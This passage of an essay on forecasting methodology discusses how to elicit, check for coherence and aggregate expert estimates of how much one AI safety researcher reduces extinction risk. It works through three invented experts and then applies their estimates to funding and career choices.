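Some evidence suggests that discussion does more than this. Hanea and colleagues report experiments in which discussion improved some individual judgements and usually improved the group's. The experts tended to stay close to their original answers unless they heard a good reason to change them. But those experiments used questions with checkable answers.

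Discussion has done little to move people's estimates of existential risk up or down. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran for about five months and paid participants for persuading others, yet few changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. Such delays are a good reason to show people their implied values in the same sitting.

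More fundamentally, nobody can learn from outcomes here. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) lists four conditions that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff thought necessary for improving judgement: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear-cut outcomes, task-specific feedback, and an admission that one needs to learn. A questionnaire can supply practice but not outcomes, because nobody will ever observe what the risk would have been with twice as many researchers.

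*How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes coherence (obeying the rules of probability and logic) from correspondence (agreeing with the facts). Showing experts the values their answers imply can directly improve only their coherence. Whether correspondence also improves depends on whether they revise the less accurate answer.

Reconciling inconsistent answers sometimes makes them more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy*, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that all the possible outcomes added up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. Some of that gain must have come from the averaging. The rule that probabilities add up to 100% is also beyond dispute, unlike the assumption that returns are logarithmic, so an organiser shouldn't "correct" an expert's answers to fit that assumption.

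### Three invented experts

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, fill in the questionnaire, assuming a field of 1,000 people and a current risk of 20%. A and C leave the halving question blank.

| Expert | Halving | Doubling | One researcher | Doubling ÷ one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 points | 1 microdoom | 20,000 |
| B | 4 points | 0.5 points | 20 microdooms | 250 |
| C | – | 1 point | 1,000 microdooms | 10 |

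A is the expert from the running example, whose two answers are 29-fold apart after a logarithmic conversion.

Suppose A's answer to the 10% question was 0.25 percentage points for 100 people, an average of 25 microdooms each. That fits the doubling answer better than it fits the answer of 1 microdoom for one person. It isn't conclusive, because A gave both the 10% and doubling answers in percentage points and may have scaled down the doubling answer to get the 10% one. The interviewer should still ask what A meant by 1 microdoom. If A meant "a tiny amount", A will probably want to raise it. If A was picturing a new graduate on a short contract, the 1 microdoom and doubling answers may both be right, and the interviewer should ask again about an average researcher.

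B's answers are consistent with each other under diminishing returns, although B valued the next researcher at 20 microdooms, nearly three times the 7.2 obtained by converting the doubling answer logarithmically. B also said that halving the field would add 4 points of risk. With diminishing returns, the doubling and halving answers together put the next researcher's value anywhere from 5 to 80 microdooms, a range that includes 20.

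B's three answers nearly fit a single curve. In B's estimates, going from 500 to 1,000 people removes eight times as much risk as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If each doubling removes an eighth as much risk as the one before, the next researcher is worth about 17 microdooms, close to B's answer of 20. On this curve, unlimited growth would remove only about 0.57 percentage points of risk in total, so the field would have nearly run out of useful things to do. With 250 people, the risk would be 56%.

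An interviewer should read those consequences back to B and ask whether they sound right. B might say yes, believing that a few hundred people do all the work that matters. Or B might realise that the 4 points came from imagining the best half of the field leaving. Either way, a gap between B's answer and the logarithmic conversion is no reason to ask B to revise the answer.

C has the opposite problem to A. At 1,000 microdooms each, ten recruits would reduce the risk as much as C expects a thousand to. Under diminishing returns, halving the field would then raise the risk by at least 50 points, from 20% to 70% or more. C might accept that, but with a 20% risk, the next researcher in a field of 1,000 can't be worth more than 800 microdooms, because losing the whole field could raise the risk by at most 80 points.

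The most likely explanation is that C mistook what the number measures. One person is a thousandth of a field of 1,000, and a thousandth is exactly 1,000 microdooms. If C meant a thousandth of the benefit of doubling, the answer is 10 microdooms, which fits the logarithmic conversion well. If C meant a thousandth of the 20% risk, the answer is 200, still about 14 times that conversion. C could also have had an extraordinary person in mind. The questionnaire asks for reasons because only C can say which explanation is right.

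### Combining the experts

Suppose that A now raises the value of one researcher to 25 microdooms, B changes nothing, and C drops to 10.

| Expert | Converted from doubling | One researcher, before feedback | One researcher, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 14 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Median | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 17 | 340 | 18 |

All values are in microdooms. The medians before feedback, 14 and 20, are close only because A and C erred in opposite directions. A reader can tell from the means, 17 and 340, that something is wrong, but not who made the mistake. A report should therefore include the median, the mean and the individual answers. In principle, a decision-maker wants the mean if each expert is equally likely to be right, but the mean of 340 is almost entirely due to C's mistake.

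The spread between experts should appear next to the spread between questions. Before feedback, the converted doubling answers differed by a factor of four from one expert to another, while a typical expert's own two answers differed by a factor of 29, so in this group the estimate depended more on which question was asked than on who answered it.

The close agreement after feedback is weak evidence, because A and C based their new numbers on their doubling answers. The answers from before feedback are better for studying how experts think, while a decision-maker will want the later ones, along with a note of how much each person's answer changed. A commenter on NunoSempere's experiment suggested using the size of such a change to measure how fragile the original answer was.

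Analysts should convert each expert's answers before averaging them, because multiplying the average risk by the average share removed can give a figure that no expert believes. If an expert has given enough answers to suggest a curve, the conversion should use it, which gives 17 microdooms for B instead of 7.

Repairing contradictions before averaging can also give a different result from repairing them afterward. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts. Amira gives a 50% chance that a pandemic will come in a certain year and a 10% chance that it won't. Benito gives 20% and 60%. Scaling each person's numbers up to total 100% and then averaging gives a 54% chance of a pandemic, while averaging before scaling gives 50%. If the repair instead adds the same amount to both of a person's numbers, the order makes no difference. For safety researchers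 it's better to repair first, because C can explain the 1,000 but nobody can explain the 340.

Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting experts by seniority, citations or self-ratings, and would use only past performance on similar questions. No such record exists for estimates of safety researchers' value. Another option is to give more weight to people whose answers are coherent, which requires only two logically related answers from each. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for the idea that coherence can be a sign of knowledge, but also found that weighting by it sometimes makes the result less accurate, especially when the weighting is most extreme. Here it would give B nearly all the weight, though B may just be better at arithmetic.

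Equal weights are easier to defend, except when many of the experts have probably heard the same arguments. If eight of ten work at the same laboratory, for example, a plain average gives that laboratory 80% of the weight. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a method for this situation and applies it to estimates of the chance of a pump failure from two groups of engineering experts, ten in all. Because answers were more strongly correlated within groups than between them, the method gave the two groups more equal weight than a plain average would.

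According to the studies that Hanea and colleagues review, five to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average. They also mention cases where it is better not to average, mostly when rival schools of thought give very different numbers. If half the experts think nobody has a promising approach to alignment and the other half think steady progress will solve it, the average describes neither view, and readers would learn more from two separate figures.

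### Which answer to trust

One practical reason to trust the doubling answer is that its plausible range is easier to judge. Many experts have seen the field double, though they haven't seen how that changed the risk. Converting the answer to a value for one added person also introduces little error, because most ordinary curves give a factor between 1 and 2.

Other fields also derive quantities that are hard to estimate from easier ones. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a Dutch study of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing. The experts didn't know enough to estimate the model's coefficients, so the organisers asked about quantities they were familiar with and calculated the coefficients from the answers. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those experts knew the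 quantities they estimated. Rounding can also distort the doubling answer. An expert who expects a fall of 0.05 points but thinks in whole percentages has to choose between 0 and 1, and may say "1%", which is 20 times too high.

Asking about one additional researcher directly addresses what a job-seeker wants to know, without needing a curve to convert the value of doubling the field into the value of one person. A research manager has watched individual recruits succeed and fail, and may know of a bottleneck that makes the next hire unusually valuable or nearly useless. However, Linch Zhang, one of NunoSempere's six participants, commented that he has very little intuition for what a piece of research changed unless he has thought about it deeply, because most of its impact depends on whether a few specific chains of events happen. This is a more serious problem when estimating the value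 of one researcher than of a thousand, because rare successes partly average out across a large group.

Perhaps neither answer is reliable. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics where experts have knowledge that supports predictions from topics where no such experts exist. The effect of safety research on the chance of catastrophe could easily be a topic without such experts. An expert whose answer changes tenfold whenever someone rewords the question probably has no settled view to report, and averaging the answers of several such experts won't produce one.

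If an expert can't explain the gap between the two answers, the doubling answer seems the better starting point, mainly because a careless answer is likely to be off by less. Plausible-sounding answers to the doubling question range from perhaps 0.1 to 20 points, a factor of 200. For one researcher, they range from 0.01 to 1,000 microdooms, a factor of 100,000. The narrower range limits the size of likely mistakes but doesn't show that the doubling answer is right. An expert who has a specific reason for the one-researcher answer, such as a known shortage of mentors, should keep it.

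### What to do with a range

A funder can often choose between options even when the experts' estimates vary widely. Suppose a programme would add 100 average researchers, and the best alternative use of the money would remove 500 microdooms. The programme is better if each researcher would remove more than about 5. Of the three experts' six estimates before feedback, only A's 1 microdoom is lower than that, so another half-hour with A would be more useful than recruiting a fourth expert. If the alternative would remove 5,000 microdooms, the threshold rises to about 50, and the only estimate above it is C's 1,000, which C has withdrawn.

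The choice is harder if the alternative would remove, say, 1,500 microdooms, because some of the remaining estimates are higher than that and others are lower. The funder could then pay for 20 researchers and see whether good candidates and mentors turn up before paying for the rest. The funder could also check the experts' 10% answers, which are for an expansion of exactly 100 people and so need no conversion.

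Someone choosing between two jobs in AI safety may not need a figure in microdooms. The field-wide estimate scales the value of both jobs equally, so the choice depends on where they would do more and better work.

The range does matter to someone choosing between AI safety and another career. A's original answers were 1 and 29 microdooms. If inexperience, a short stay and the chance of displacing someone else reduce this person's contribution to a tenth of the average, they would lower extinction risk by 0.1 to 2.9 microdooms, saving roughly 800 to 23,000 lives in expectation among people alive today. If donations from the other career would save 300 lives, safety work saves more at both ends of the range. If they would save 5,000, the choice depends on which of A's answers is closer to the truth.

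The lower end could also be negative. In the comments on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a commenter defending the estimates admits that they have "gigantic error bars" and expects some people's work to do more harm than good, though everyone seems to disagree about whose. A job-seeker who takes that seriously should spend more time choosing what to work on than narrowing the estimate for an average researcher.
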